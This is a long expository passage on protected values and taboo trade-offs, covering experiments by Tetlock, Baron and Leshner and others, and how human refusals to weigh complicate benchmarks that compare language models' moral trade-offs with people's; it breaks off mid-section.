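# Protected values and taboo trade-offs: judging AI against people who refuse to weigh

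## What are protected values, and why do they leave a gap in human reference judgements?

A protected value is one that its holder says nobody should give up for any benefit, however great. Human life is the standard example, and people talk the same way about their children, friendships and votes, and about endangered species. These values are a problem for the many AI evaluations that test whether a model trades one human value against another the way people do. Such a test needs a reference judgement, meaning one or more human answers to compare with the model's. When people decline to make the trade, the test has no human trade-off to use.

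A hospital dilemma from moral psychology shows the difficulty. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, described an administrator named Robert who can pay for a liver transplant for Johnny, a five-year-old boy, or spend the same $1,000,000 on other hospital needs, such as better equipment and higher salaries for doctors. Their participants only judged Robert's decision. Suppose that a researcher instead asks for the decision itself, and puts the question to a language model and to 100 people. Thirty-five people pay for the transplant, 25 spend the money on other needs, and 40 write that nobody should weigh a child against equipment. The model's answer is to pay for the transplant. (The dilemma is real; the figures are hypothetical.)

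The model gave the same answer as 58% of the 60 people who chose, but only 35% of all 100. If a researcher assumes that the 40 objectors were on Johnny's side, agreement rises to 75%. We can't tell from the answers alone which figure is right, and the objectors might reasonably object to all three.

### How evaluations compare a model with people

The crudest way to compare a model with people is to count how often it chooses the option most people chose. A finer comparison uses choice shares, so that if 70% of people pick the first option, a good match picks it about 70% of the time. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) used both. It gave language models 14 pairs of patients competing for one kidney, in the order in which human participants had seen them, and repeated this 60 times per model. Minority choices made up 17.31% of people's answers, but only between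 0.24% and 6.19% of answers from models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer systems have since overtaken. So a model could side with the human majority every time and still fail to reflect how divided people are.

A third approach estimates and compares the weights behind the choices. *Utility Engineering* (2025) elicits preferences from language models, computes utilities from them and derives exchange rates between goods. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studies how language models weigh competing aims, using a cognitive science model of how speakers do so in polite speech. An evaluator learns more from estimated weights than from a tally of choices, because the weights predict answers to new questions, but estimating them requires more assumptions about the chooser.

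The assumption is easiest to see in the simplest weighting model:

V = w1 × lives saved − w2 × money spent

Here V is the net value of an option, and the weights w1 and w2 are how much a life and a dollar count. Doing nothing has value zero, so the chooser pays whenever V is positive. For one life at a cost of M, that means w1 − w2 × M > 0, or w1/w2 > M. The ratio w1/w2 is the exchange rate, which economists call the marginal rate of substitution. It is the most money the chooser would give up to save one more life. Doubling both weights changes no choice, because only their ratio matters.

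Someone who agrees to spend $1 million to save one life but turns down $3 million has an exchange rate of between $1 million and $3 million per life. Asking about $2 million halves that interval, and a few more questions narrow it as far as needed.

Suppose a respondent says that the hospital must save the child whatever it costs, and agrees to $1 million, to $3 million and to $100 million. Each answer raises the lower bound on her exchange rate, but none gives an upper bound. Setting w2 to zero would reproduce her choices, but it would also imply that she doesn't care whether the same operation costs $1 million or $100 million, and she very probably does. The other obvious option is to make w1 infinite. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues doubt that infinite utility is a coherent idea, though they observe that people with such values act as if the value had it. Some choice modellers keep the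 weights finite and add a penalty to any option that gains money at the expense of a life.

A different respondent writes "you can't put a price on a child" and leaves the boxes empty. Her answer sets neither an upper nor a lower bound on her exchange rate, because she has not compared anything. Both women might describe their position as "never, at any price", but a data set that codes them the same way would lose the fact that the second made no comparison.

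Choices over a finite list of prices also can't distinguish a very high price from a refusal to trade at any price, whether the chooser is a person or a model. Answers vary from one occasion to the next, so researchers often define the price as the amount at which a chooser accepts half the time. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) did this with six language models, using sums from €0.10 to €1,000 as compensation for various inconveniences. For a painful stimulus at half the tolerance threshold, four of the models began to accept at €1 to €5, GPT-4o's price was almost €150, and Mixtral refused every sum. By this definition Mixtral has no price for that pain, but a scale that stops at €1,000 can't show whether it would have accepted €1 million. For people, at least, researchers can also consider what they say about the trade.

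### Protected values and sacred values

Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, give the standard definition of protected values as values that resist trade-offs with other values, particularly economic ones. They theorize that this resistance comes from deontological rules, which forbid or require kinds of action instead of ranking outcomes. On this theory, a person with a protected value for life worries about taking part in an exchange of lives for money, as well as about how many people survive. Ritov and Baron (1999), in *Protected values and omission bias*, derived one of the predictions that follow from the theory but not from the definition alone, that people with protected values should object more to harmful acts than to harmful omissions. They found this correlation in three experiments.

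The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues use the term "sacred value" for any value that a moral community treats, openly or tacitly, as having "infinite or transcendental significance" that rules out comparison with ordinary goods.

The two definitions mostly cover the same cases (life against money satisfies both), and writers often use the terms interchangeably. But a protected value belongs to a person and is identified by what that person says about trade-offs, while a sacred value belongs to a community and is identified partly by how members treat someone who breaks the rule. Someone might refuse every offer for a tree her grandfather planted, though no community holds that tree sacred. Someone else might privately see nothing wrong with selling a kidney, though their community treats human organs as beyond price. An evaluator should therefore ask people about their own trade-offs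 to test whether a model matches individuals, and about their community's reactions to violations to test whether it respects a group's norms.

Under both definitions, people can hold a protected value without living up to it. Tetlock and colleagues stress that a community's declared policy is an expressed preference, which its actual choices may contradict. Baron and Leshner assume that people violate their protected values in practice, but argue that the values are still relevant to policy, since people may want public decisions to follow a standard they don't meet themselves. This seems right, but it leaves an evaluator with two candidate standards, what people declare and what they do, which may well differ.

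Whether a choice provokes resistance depends on the kinds of values in conflict. A routine trade-off is between two ordinary goods, as when someone pays a cleaner to save time. A taboo trade-off sets a protected value against an ordinary good, such as Johnny's transplant against the hospital's equipment. A tragic trade-off is between protected values. In a version from the same study, Robert has one liver for two dying boys, and money is not involved.

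Higher moral stakes do not always make a decision harder. Hanselmann and Tanner, in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, proposed that sacred values can make a decision easier, because people who treat a value as inviolable have no weighing to do. Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu (2025) gave the same scenarios to AI models in *Crocodile Tears*. In their summary of the human pattern, people find tragic trade-offs hardest, routine ones next and taboo ones easiest. A quick, confident human answer to a taboo trade-off may therefore come from a rule that excluded one option at the start. The written answer looks the same as one from someone who weighed both sides and found a large difference.

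### Why some exchanges offend

People put prices on houses all day without embarrassment, so the offence at a price on a child needs explaining. Fiske and Tetlock (1997), in *Taboo Trade-offs*, trace it to a mismatch of rules. On their account people organise social life with four basic models:

- Communal Sharing treats the members of a group as equivalent and keeps no accounts. Close families often work this way.
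- Authority Ranking puts people in an order, as armies do.
- Equality Matching keeps turns and favours in balance, as in a car pool.
- Market Pricing uses ratios, such as prices, wages and rents.

They liken each model to a type of measurement scale. Communal Sharing supplies only categories, Authority Ranking an order, Equality Matching differences that people can add and subtract, and Market Pricing ratios. In the weighting model, an exchange rate is the ratio w1/w2, so asking for one already treats the question as Market Pricing. When people see a relationship as communal, the request applies the wrong rule, and they react to that before doing any arithmetic.

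One of their examples is a mother who offers to nurse her sick child if the child signs a contract to repay her at $30 an hour, with interest, on reaching 21. The amount owed would be easy to calculate. In another, a woman asks to join a car pool in which everyone drives one day in five, and proposes to drive only every eighth time because she has a Mercedes. The others would probably find this offensive, although they make much the same comparison between comfort and cost whenever they buy a car.

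Fiske and Tetlock use such cases to distinguish two things called incommensurability. Some comparisons are hard because people lack experience or a common scale. Others undermine one of the things compared, so that seriously asking what a friendship is worth in dollars is already a failure of friendship. Clearer survey wording and practice should help with comparisons that are merely hard, but do little for those that people think nobody ought to make. More time to think may even make matters worse. In the hospital study, observers were angrier at an administrator who had thought long about the money.

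The account also predicts how much an exchange will offend. The four models form a rough moral order, with Communal Sharing at the top and Market Pricing at the bottom, and offence grows with the number of steps downwards. The worst case is a move from top to bottom, such as paying for a kidney. Moves upwards bother people far less. Buying someone a birthday present is acceptable, for example, but selling a present you were given looks crass. Which goods fall under which model varies by culture. According to Fiske and Tetlock, people in 19th-century West Africa found it respectable to discuss how many brass rods to exchange for a wife, but would have thought it bizarre to name a price for a millet field. A list of protected values drawn up in one country is therefore a doubtful standard for judging a model with users in many countries.

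The paper offers hypotheses, supported by ethnography, pilot data and many imagined cases. It describes the moral order as a general tendency and leaves it to later research whether anyone can measure the distances between the models.

Economists object, more basically, that people make these trades whether they admit it or not. Every evening at the office is an evening away from the family, and every hospital budget implies some price for a life. Fiske and Tetlock grant this, but reply that people mostly make such trades through habit and routine, without comparing the two sides, and that they resist making the comparison explicit. An evaluator could still take the implicit price in a hospital budget as the human standard, but would then be judging the model's explicit answer against a number that many of the people behind the budget would refuse to state.

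### Refusal, outrage and incoherence

People who don't weigh respond in several ways, and each leaves a different mark in the data.

Refusal means declining to choose, to name a price or to accept the question. *What's bad is easy*, by Lichtenstein, Gregory and Irwin, starts from the observation that people will not make some choices because they are so repugnant, and uses 22 scenarios to separate taboo choices from those that are only difficult or confusing. A blank answer could mean any of these. An answer of "the two are equal" differs from refusal because the weighting model can represent it as a choice exactly at the exchange rate, where V is zero. Adding an "incomparable" button to a survey would help, though *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) points out that this assumes respondents can reliably tell incomparability from indifference or uncertainty. The problem doesn't arise in most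 of the preference data that developers use to align AI systems because, as *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects, the format makes people state a preference every time.

Moral outrage combines harsh judgement of a person's character, anger, and support for punishing that person. Its target is whoever weighs the protected value, or sometimes whoever asks others to weigh it. Participants in the hospital study rated Robert's decision and said whether he should lose his job. Those answers can't be compared with a model's own choice between Johnny and the equipment. To use them as reference judgements, an evaluator would have to ask the model about Robert as well, or ask people what they think of the model.

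Incoherence is harder to establish. Suppose a respondent says no sum of money could justify letting Johnny die, and ten minutes later refuses him a $3 million transplant because the money would keep a hospital ward open. Her first answer implies that his life is worth more than any sum and her second that it is worth less than $3 million, so no pair of weights reproduces both. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone redescribes it as a routine or tragic one. But a ward saves lives too, so perhaps she faced a tragic trade-off the second time and was answering a different question. A change of answer shows incoherence only if the wording changed while the facts stayed the same.

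A stricter test is transitivity, which requires anyone who ranks A above B and B above C to rank A above C. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested five language models and found that their moral choices often fitted no consistent ranking, and that averaging each model's answers hid this instability. It also cites evidence that human choices, including moral judgements, are transitive under suitable probabilistic models. If so, human incoherence about protected values probably involves shifts between framings more than circular rankings.

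Refusing to weigh a value differs from ordinary disagreement. If one person would spend up to $2 million to save a life and another up to $9 million, each has an exchange rate, and a survey can report the whole spread. A model can match that spread, its middle, or one group within it. Refusals are harder to fit into the spread. Suppose that 60 people in a sample of 100 have exchange rates and 40 say that no cost is too high. If "no cost is too high" is treated as larger than every number, the sample still has a median, because more than half of the answers are finite, but it no longer has a finite mean. If the 40 rejected the question instead, even the median can't be determined, because nobody knows whether to place them above or below the others.

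## How do people react to someone who weighs a protected value against money?

People who would never put a price on a child often have firm views about anyone who does. Those views are useful because researchers can collect them even from people who leave every pricing question blank. Most of the evidence comes from Tetlock and colleagues, who ran five experiments on how people defend sacred values. They predicted that observers would respond to a taboo trade-off with moral outrage, and that people who had only read about the trade-off would engage in moral cleansing, meaning acts that reaffirm the threatened value. If people object to the comparison itself, as Fiske and Tetlock argue, they should be more offended by someone who spends a long time on it than by someone who dismisses it at once, even if both save the child.

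### What activists thought money should not buy

For Experiment 1, the researchers recruited 127 undergraduates between 1991 and 1994 from campus political groups ranging from the Libertarian Party to a Marxist youth league. The students judged 14 kinds of purchase. Five were routine: food, a house, a house cleaner, a doctor's care and a lawyer's defence. The other nine were taboo: organs for transplant, surrogate motherhood, the right to adopt an orphan, votes, US citizenship, the right to a jury trial, sex, someone to serve one's jail sentence and someone to do one's military service.

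The students used seven-point scales to say whether each purchase should be banned, how immoral it was, and how angry or upset it made them. They also rated how cruel, irrational or crazy someone would have to be to permit it. Another question, about people who merely tolerate such trades, asked how the students would react to a student politician who refused to oppose funding for a group that had invited a speaker in favour of selling adoption rights. The answers tended to rise and fall together (the character judgements and the emotions correlated at 0.52), so the researchers combined them into one outrage score.

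Mean outrage was 4.48 for the taboo purchases and 2.68 for the routine ones. The taboo mean is only a little above the middle of the scale, but it averages over things as different as prostitution and vote-buying, and some presumably drew much stronger reactions than others.

Reactions also depended on politics. Liberals, conservatives and socialists all objected strongly to the taboo purchases, while libertarians showed almost no outrage. Socialists disliked even the routine purchases more than the other groups did, and liberals objected more than conservatives to buying medical and legal services. Students on the same campuses therefore disagreed about what counts as an ordinary market transaction.

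These groups were small. Students had to belong to a political organisation and also give the matching answers on policy, which left 12 libertarians, 34 liberals, 30 conservatives and 14 Marxist socialists. The selection was also partly circular, because students had to oppose state interference in any form of consensual sex to count as libertarians, and prostitution was one of the nine taboo purchases. Twelve students are enough to show that outrage at these trades isn't universal, but far too few to show how libertarians in general respond. An evaluator who took a single average over such a sample would describe the libertarians badly and slightly understate everyone else's outrage.

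Libertarians did get angry in their written comments, but mostly at "moral busy bodies" who they said invent harms to third parties to justify regulation. A language model that lectured one of these students on why nobody should sell a kidney might well make that student angry.

### The administrator who hesitates

Experiment 2 used Robert, the hospital administrator, and 228 participants. Each participant read one of eight versions of his story, because the researchers varied three features and gave each of them two settings (a 2 × 2 × 2 design):

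- Robert faced either the taboo choice, between Johnny and the hospital's other needs, or the tragic one, between Johnny and another boy.
- He found the decision easy and made it quickly, or found it very difficult and made it only after much time and thought.
- He saved Johnny, or he didn't.

If the participants were spread evenly, about 28 people read each version. They rated the decision on scales such as good to bad and wise to foolish, and reported feelings such as disgust. These answers formed the outrage score. A separate punishment score combined support for removing Robert from his job, support for punishing him and willingness to end a friendship with him. Both scores ran from 1 to 7.

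| Trade-off | Robert's thinking | Robert's choice | Outrage | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | Long | Other hospital needs | 5.71 | 4.13 |
| Taboo | Quick | Other hospital needs | 5.14 | 3.35 |
| Taboo | Long | Johnny | 3.43 | 3.13 |
| Taboo | Quick | Johnny | 1.51 | 1.66 |
| Tragic | Long | Other boy | 3.33 | 2.24 |
| Tragic | Long | Johnny | 3.05 | 1.92 |
| Tragic | Quick | Other boy | 4.31 | 3.37 |
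| Tragic | Quick | Johnny | 4.43 | 3.29 |

In the taboo case, observers' outrage depended heavily on what Robert chose. It averaged 5.41 when he kept the money for the hospital and 2.45 when he saved Johnny by paying for his transplant. It also depended on how long he deliberated. When he saved Johnny at once, outrage was 1.51, the lowest of any version. When he saved him after long thought, it was 3.43. That difference of 1.92 points is about two thirds as large as the average difference between saving Johnny and turning him down.

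Long deliberation had the opposite effect in the tragic case, where Robert had to choose which of two boys to save. It lowered outrage from 4.37 to 3.18. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that observers saw a slow decision as a sign that he respected the gravity of the choice. Outrage was almost the same whether he saved Johnny (3.72) or the other boy (3.81).

Most of the effect of deliberation on outrage comes from the versions in which Robert saved Johnny. When he chose the hospital, the difference in outrage between slow and quick decisions (5.71 against 5.14) was not statistically significant. Most of the rating scales ran from favourable to unfavourable, with a midpoint of 4, so a score of 3.43 is still mildly favourable. Observers gave Robert much less credit for saving Johnny when he hesitated than when he decided quickly, but they didn't, on balance, condemn him.

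People most wanted to punish the Robert who thought for a long time and then chose the hospital. His punishment score of 4.13 was significantly higher than all the others. They were about as willing to punish the Robert who agonised and then saved Johnny (3.13) as the Robert who quickly chose the hospital (3.35). Deliberation therefore counted against Robert when he made the "wrong" choice, though this showed more in how much people wanted to punish him than in how they rated his decision.

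A record of choices alone would not distinguish between the two Roberts who saved Johnny, although human observers judged them very differently. This is a problem when comparing an AI with people. A benchmark that stored only the final answer would give a model full marks for saving the child, whether it had dismissed the money immediately or written a page about the price of equipment. Such a record would be even less useful in the tragic case, because it would show only which boy Robert saved, while observers mostly judged how he decided.

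The experiment can't show which part of "how he decided" people objected to, because the quick Robert also found the decision easy and the slow Robert found it difficult. Nobody read about an administrator who knew his answer immediately but took a week to confirm the costs, or one who was torn but had ten seconds to decide. Observers may dislike the delay, the inner conflict, or the weighing of money against a life that they infer from both. In people these usually occur together, but in a machine one can easily occur without the others.

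### Moral cleansing

In Experiment 1, the researchers measured moral cleansing by asking students how willing they were to volunteer against a fictitious ballot proposition to legalise the sale of adoption rights. Half the students answered before judging the 14 purchases and half answered afterwards. Mean willingness was higher in the "after" group than in the "before" group among both liberals (5.68 versus 4.35) and conservatives (5.46 versus 4.48). Libertarians stayed near 2.1 and Marxists near 5.4 in either order, but each half included only about six or seven of each, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

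Experiment 2 replaced the ballot campaign with a city campaign to increase organ donations. Willingness to volunteer averaged 4.88 after a taboo story and 4.06 after a tragic one. For the taboo stories, it averaged 5.33 if Robert had thought for a long time and 4.46 if he had decided quickly. Willingness was close to its maximum even when he thought for a long time and then saved Johnny, although outrage at that version was muted. Tetlock and colleagues suggested after the fact that readers could hardly condemn a man who had done the right thing, but felt that it was a close call and that the next child might be less lucky.

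They offer two explanations for cleansing in general and think both may be true. The first is that merely contemplating a taboo trade-off makes people feel contaminated, and they recover by reaffirming the value. The second is that people are responding practically to a problem the questionnaire brought to their attention, such as a movement to sell babies or a shortage of organs.

The simplest form of the practical reading fits Experiment 2 rather poorly. Both the taboo and the tragic stories mention a shortage of donors, and in the tragic one that shortage is the reason a boy goes without a liver. People who only wanted to relieve the shortage should have volunteered at least as readily after the tragic story, but they volunteered less. A defender could reply that Robert's hesitation in the taboo story signals a different threat, that next time money may be chosen over a life. The contamination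 reading also lacks direct evidence here, since the researchers did not ask participants in these two experiments whether they felt contaminated.

In Experiment 4, participants played insurance agents and set a price based on neighbourhood risk. Some then learned that the highest rates fell mostly on Black residents. Racial liberals who learned this cut their average price by $190, compared with $22 for everyone else, and expressed more interest in a rally for racial equality. But they also became more willing to help search for a missing student, which has nothing to do with race. They seem to have wanted to do something decent in general, more than to repair one particular value.

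The cleansing effects in the trade-off experiments were modest. They explained 7% of the variation in Experiment 2, and 8% in Experiment 1 after the researchers excluded libertarians and Marxists. The measures were stated intentions, and nobody recorded how much people went on to volunteer. Survey designers should still consider question order. If judging a list of taboo purchases raises people's stated commitment to a value by a point or more on a seven-point scale, asking about such trades early in a questionnaire may change the later answers meant to serve as reference judgements.

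### Replications and other populations

Neither experiment appears to have a published direct replication, which is a weakness because the groups were small and the data are old. The closest related work concerns decision speed in general. According to Garza-Elorduy (2024), in *Replication of Study ‘How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character’*, Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro found that people judged quick moral decisions more positively, and quick immoral decisions more harshly, than slow ones.

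This suggests a simpler account of Robert's treatment, in which observers may just take a quick decision as a sign that he had no doubts. That would make a good choice look better and a bad one look worse. It would explain why the quick rescue of Johnny earned the most approval, but it would also predict that choosing the hospital quickly should be judged more harshly than choosing it after long thought. The results point the other way, weakly for outrage and more clearly for punishment. Protected values may therefore be a special case, in which reluctance doesn't excuse a bad choice because the weighing is itself part of the offence. But this conclusion depends on two groups of roughly 28 people, whose results most need replicating.

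Evidence from outside the United States mostly concerns other kinds of threat to sacred values. *Omission and Compromise* applies the concept to political groups in Italy. In *Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values*, supporters of an Al Qaeda associate learned that their peers were less willing than they were to fight and die for a value. They reported more outrage when the value was sacred to them than when it was merely important. Judging from the statistical tests, the sample was about 30 people, and the experiment involved no money. The experiment shows that outrage over sacred values is not limited to American students, but it doesn't show whether people elsewhere would think less of Robert for hesitating.

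The word "outrage" also covers different measures in these experiments. The neuroimaging study averaged anger, contempt and disgust. Experiment 1 added judgements of character and support for sanctions, whereas Experiment 2 relied mainly on ratings of the decision and scored punishment separately. An evaluator therefore can't pool these numbers or compare a 4.5 from one scale with a 4.5 from another. Tetlock and colleagues leave open when outrage is one reaction and when it is several reactions. The redescriptions that Tetlock reports can also soften outrage at a given trade.

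### When the decision-maker is a machine

No study seems to have tested whether people's outrage depends on how long a machine takes to weigh a life against a sum of money. The nearest evidence concerns moral trade-offs in general. Yang's *Reverence over Rapidness* summarises 12 preregistered experiments with 6,971 participants, who appreciated slower AI decisions more in moral trade-offs than in non-moral ones with the same structure. The cases included resource allocation and the trolley problem, in which diverting a runaway trolley kills one person to save several. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed either the moral content or the trade-off, but it persisted even when the slower decision led to worse results.

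Yang attributes this mainly to people overextending their intuitions about good moral decision-makers to machines. That fits the tragic half of the hospital experiment, where people approved of Robert when he thought for a long time, since the trolley problem is also a choice between lives. If people apply their intuitions about human decision-makers to machines, they should also think less of a machine that hesitates over money, as they did of Robert. This is an inference, because Yang's summary gives no separate result for taboo trade-offs.

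There is good reason to doubt that the whole pattern will transfer to AI. When a person saves a child instantly, observers can assume that the person never considered the money, but they may not assume this of a machine. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022), in *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*, asked 707 people how an employee and an algorithm would each make one of seven decisions at a health insurance company. People expected the algorithm to rely more on measurable costs and benefits, by 0.83 points on a five-point scale, and the difference was similar for all seven decisions. Observers might therefore think that a machine that answered instantly had weighed the money quickly.

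In their next study, another 706 people imagined that their insurer was replacing an employee with an algorithm. They rated how likely they were to switch companies on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 1.81 if the algorithm would choose who received advertisements and 3.38 if it would decide whether to cover a prescribed medicine. Of the seven decisions, the medicine decision is the closest to a taboo trade-off, and it was also the one where people found maximising outcomes least acceptable. Dietvorst and Bartels also found that people object to human employees whom a company has trained to maximise outcomes in moral trade-offs. It seems that people object largely to the method, and object to algorithms because they expect algorithms to use it.

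How long AI takes to reply also affects how people see it when morality isn't involved. NYU Tandon's *Why Faster AI Isn't Always Better* describes an experiment in which 240 people used a chatbot for writing and advice. Those who received replies after two seconds rated them as less thoughtful and less useful than those who waited nine or twenty seconds did. If people preferred a slow model on moral questions, an evaluator would need to subtract this general effect before attributing any of the preference to the protected value. Yang's comparison with non-moral trade-offs does this, at least in part.

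Blame is harder to carry over to a machine, because some of the questions asked about Robert have no obvious equivalent. A hospital can stop using an AI system, which is roughly like firing it, but few people have a friendship with one to end. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) addresses this by dividing blame into judgements about what an agent knew, what it wanted and what its action caused. It compares AI systems with corporations as well as individual people, which helps because people already blame corporations without treating them as human beings.

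Whether people judge an AI differently from a human can depend on the question they are asked. PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents* reports an experiment in which people rated actions in the trolley problem as equally wrong whether a human or an AI took them, but blamed the AI more. The experiment found no such gap in blame in the footbridge version, where stopping the trolley means pushing someone off a bridge. A single outrage score that combined wrongness with blame would have obscured this result.

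These reactions matter more now that many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and some products show users part of it. Participants in the hospital experiment knew only that Robert had thought for a long time. A user who reads a reasoning trace can see the comparison itself, perhaps with a figure for what $1,000,000 of equipment would buy. If the explicit comparison is what offends people, a trace should lower approval of the model more than a silent delay of the same length. If people already assume that machines calculate, the trace might lower approval very little, because it only confirms what they expected. Both outcomes are plausible, and applying the results about Robert to reasoning traces remains an inference until someone tests it.

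Evaluators who use one language model to grade another face a related risk. PsyPost's *Humans and AI both rate deliberate thinkers as smarter than intuitive ones* reports that language models share the human tendency to rate deliberate thinkers as more intelligent. If a grading model extends that preference to moral questions, it could reward a long and careful weighing of Johnny against the equipment, even though human observers would give more credit to an immediate decision to save him.

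## How firm and consistent are people's refusals?

A refusal is a good reference judgement only if the person would refuse again when asked in a slightly different way. "No benefit could justify this" is a strong claim, but people can tick it on a questionnaire in a couple of seconds. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) suspected that many people make the claim without trying to think of a large benefit, much as they might agree that all apples are red without thinking of green ones. They ran seven experiments to see what would change people's minds.

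### Asking for exceptions

In the first experiment, Leshner interviewed 50 students about 13 actions, such as cutting down every tree in an old-growth forest or buying clothes from a manufacturer that employs young children to sew. For each action, the students said whether it would be acceptable if the benefits were great enough, or never acceptable. They answered "never" 57% of the time. The rate ranged from 28% for eating tuna caught by boats that kill many dolphins to 90% for a company dumping its trash in a river.

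Leshner then asked the students to think of a benefit that would justify each action they had ruled out, and invited them to revise their answers. They could think of one for 53% of their refusals, but they changed their answer in only 23% of those cases, or 10% of all refusals. Students tended to have the most trouble thinking of a benefit for the most common refusals. They thought of one for 79% of refusals about tuna, but only 40% of those about dumping trash.

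In a 20-minute interview, the students could name an exception to about half of their refusals, yet they kept nine in ten of all their refusals. A student who names an exception and still answers "never" may be stubborn, or may mean "never" as a rule to live by, which a far-fetched case doesn't overturn.

In Experiment 2, people could say which they meant. Fifty people took part online, considered a similar list of actions and could tick any of ten statements. Six of these made the action acceptable for a particular kind of benefit. The other four ruled it out, with different degrees of strictness:

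- The person could not imagine any situation that would justify the action (38% of cases).
- Such situations were imaginable but did not happen in the real world (7%).
- They did happen, but people could not recognise them, so it was best never to do it (9%).
- The action was unacceptable as a general rule, but people should make exceptions if they were sure enough (28%).

The list of actions had changed a little (it now included dropping an atom bomb), so the fall from 57% to 38% doesn't measure the effect of the extra options exactly. The fall still suggests that a questionnaire with only two answers records many qualified positions as absolute. People were also more willing to accept an action to save a human life (30% of cases) than for economic benefits (11%). Someone who pictures money when reading "no matter how great the benefits" may therefore refuse an action that someone picturing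 lives would accept.

Experiment 3 combined the challenge with the longer list of answers. People who thought of a counterexample to a refusal withdrew it 40% of the time, compared with 5% when they could not think of one. The overall share of refusals fell only from 57% to 54%, because people also became stricter about some actions they had allowed the first time. Evidently, some answers change when people are asked again, even without an argument. Refusals here include "unacceptable as a general rule", so the 57% is not comparable with the 57% in the interviews.

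In Experiment 4, 63 people answered questions about eight actions twice. In between, some tried to think of counterexamples to all eight, some to four and some to none. Among those who worked on four, refusals fell from 48% to 34% for the actions they had thought about. For the other four actions, which served as a control, refusals went from 46% to 47%. Thinking of counterexamples changed people's minds only about the actions they had considered, and they don't seem to have concluded that absolute values in general were a mistake.

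People reconsidered 51 refusals. They withdrew 17 after naming a benefit that would justify the action, kept 16 despite naming one, and kept the other 18, for which they could think of none. In 20 of the 33 written answers that named a benefit, people traded like for like, such as lives for lives or species for species. These trades are closer to tragic trade-offs than to taboo ones, so an evaluator would often be wrong to infer from a withdrawn refusal that the person would now accept money for a species.

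The instructions also gave people a fairly broad hint about the answer the researchers hoped for, by telling them that they could possibly imagine a great enough benefit if they tried. Politeness may explain some of the fall from 48% to 34%. The comparison with the other four actions can't rule this out, since people received the hint only for the actions they had to reconsider.

### Small risks and small harms

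A familiar objection to people who say they would never trade a life for money is that they still cross the road to collect a cheque, which carries a small risk of death. Baron and Leshner tested this objection in an experiment. Forty-nine people played a US official deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. The wheat might bring a benefit, such as halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries, and might do harm, such as driving a wild plant to extinction. Participants rated their willingness to approve it at different probabilities of benefit and harm. They also said whether a low enough probability of harm was acceptable or whether it had to be zero.

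A small extension of the weighting model shows what an absolute value would imply:

V = q × B − p × L

B is the value of the benefit and q is its probability, while L is the loss from the harm and p is its probability. If L is infinite, p × L is infinite for every p above zero, and no finite benefit can make V positive. Someone for whom the loss is infinite should therefore reject the wheat as firmly at a risk of one in ten million as at one in ten. The table shows how often people approved the wheat when the benefit was certain.

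| Probability of harm | Approval without a protected value | Approval with a protected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 85.5% | 43.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72.4% | 28.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50.6% | 9.6% |
| 1 in 10 | 33.7% | 7.5% |

People with protected values were much more cautious than other people, but they responded to the odds in the same way. If the model describes someone who approves the wheat at one in ten million and rejects it at one in ten, her approval means that L is less than 10,000,000 × B, and her rejection means that L is more than 10 × B. That range is enormous, but it has an upper limit, whereas the answer "only if there is no harm" sets none.

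The model may also not describe her. Baron and Leshner point out that people may treat one chance in ten million as no chance. If she does this, her value is still absolute and only her handling of probability is imprecise. This defence works better for a single decision than for a policy. An official who repeatedly accepts a 10% risk of losing a species will, over many decisions, lose one in about a tenth of them. Even if the risk is tiny, an official who takes it often enough will almost certainly lose a species.

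Other answers in the same experiment are harder to defend. People called the harm unacceptable at any risk in 30% of cases when the benefit was cheaper American wheat, but in 19% when the benefit was more grain for countries with shortages or less child malnutrition. A value that no benefit can outweigh shouldn't depend on the benefit. People also took this absolute position in 11% of cases where the harm was a stomach ache for one in every million people who ate the wheat. Presumably few of them held a protected value against causing stomach aches, so they may have objected to genetic engineering itself or ticked the box without much thought.

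Experiment 7 varied both the number of harms and their probability. Fifty-two people considered ten kinds of harm, including the extinction of an animal species and the refusal of life-saving surgery to someone who can't pay, with between 1 and 125 occurrences. Earlier research had linked protected values to quantity insensitivity, the tendency to judge a violation equally bad whatever its size. But in this experiment people accepted fewer actions as the number of harms rose, and the effect was about as large for protected values as for others. When there was a one-in-ten-million chance of a single occurrence, they accepted more than half of the actions that violated a protected value.

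The questionnaire made some of this sensitivity more likely because it did not let anyone rate a worse case more favourably than a milder one. Careless answers could therefore vary only in the sensible direction. But people generally did vary their answers, though they could have given the same one every time.

The order of the questions also mattered. People who rated the risky actions first accepted 36% of those that violated their protected values, compared with 18% for people who first stated which values were protected. Baron and Leshner suggest that people tried to be consistent but succeeded mainly when they had stated their values first. If so, an evaluator can roughly double the apparent flexibility of a human sample by asking about the actions first.

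People can often choose between two protected values when they conflict. In Experiment 5, participants imagined that they were the US president and had to cut one of two programmes, such as famine relief or the enforcement of civil rights. When both programmes were protected, participants put one ahead of the other in 53% of cases, compared with 57% when the programmes were not protected. They said in only 7% of cases that cutting either would be wrong. However, in 23% of the protected cases they said that such choices can always be avoided, about twice the rate for the other programmes. Some people apparently keep their values absolute by doubting that the conflict will ever arise, which they cannot do in a benchmark made up of dilemmas.

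### Harmful acts and harmful omissions

Besides challenging people to give up a refusal, researchers have studied what the refusal is about. If protected values are rules about actions, people who hold them should show a strong omission bias, preferring harm caused by not acting to equal or smaller harm caused by acting. Ritov and Baron tested this by asking people about a river dam that threatens 20 species of fish. Opening it for a month each year would save them, but the change in water level would wipe out 2 species downstream. Participants said whether they would open the dam, and then gave the largest number of downstream extinctions at which they would still open it.

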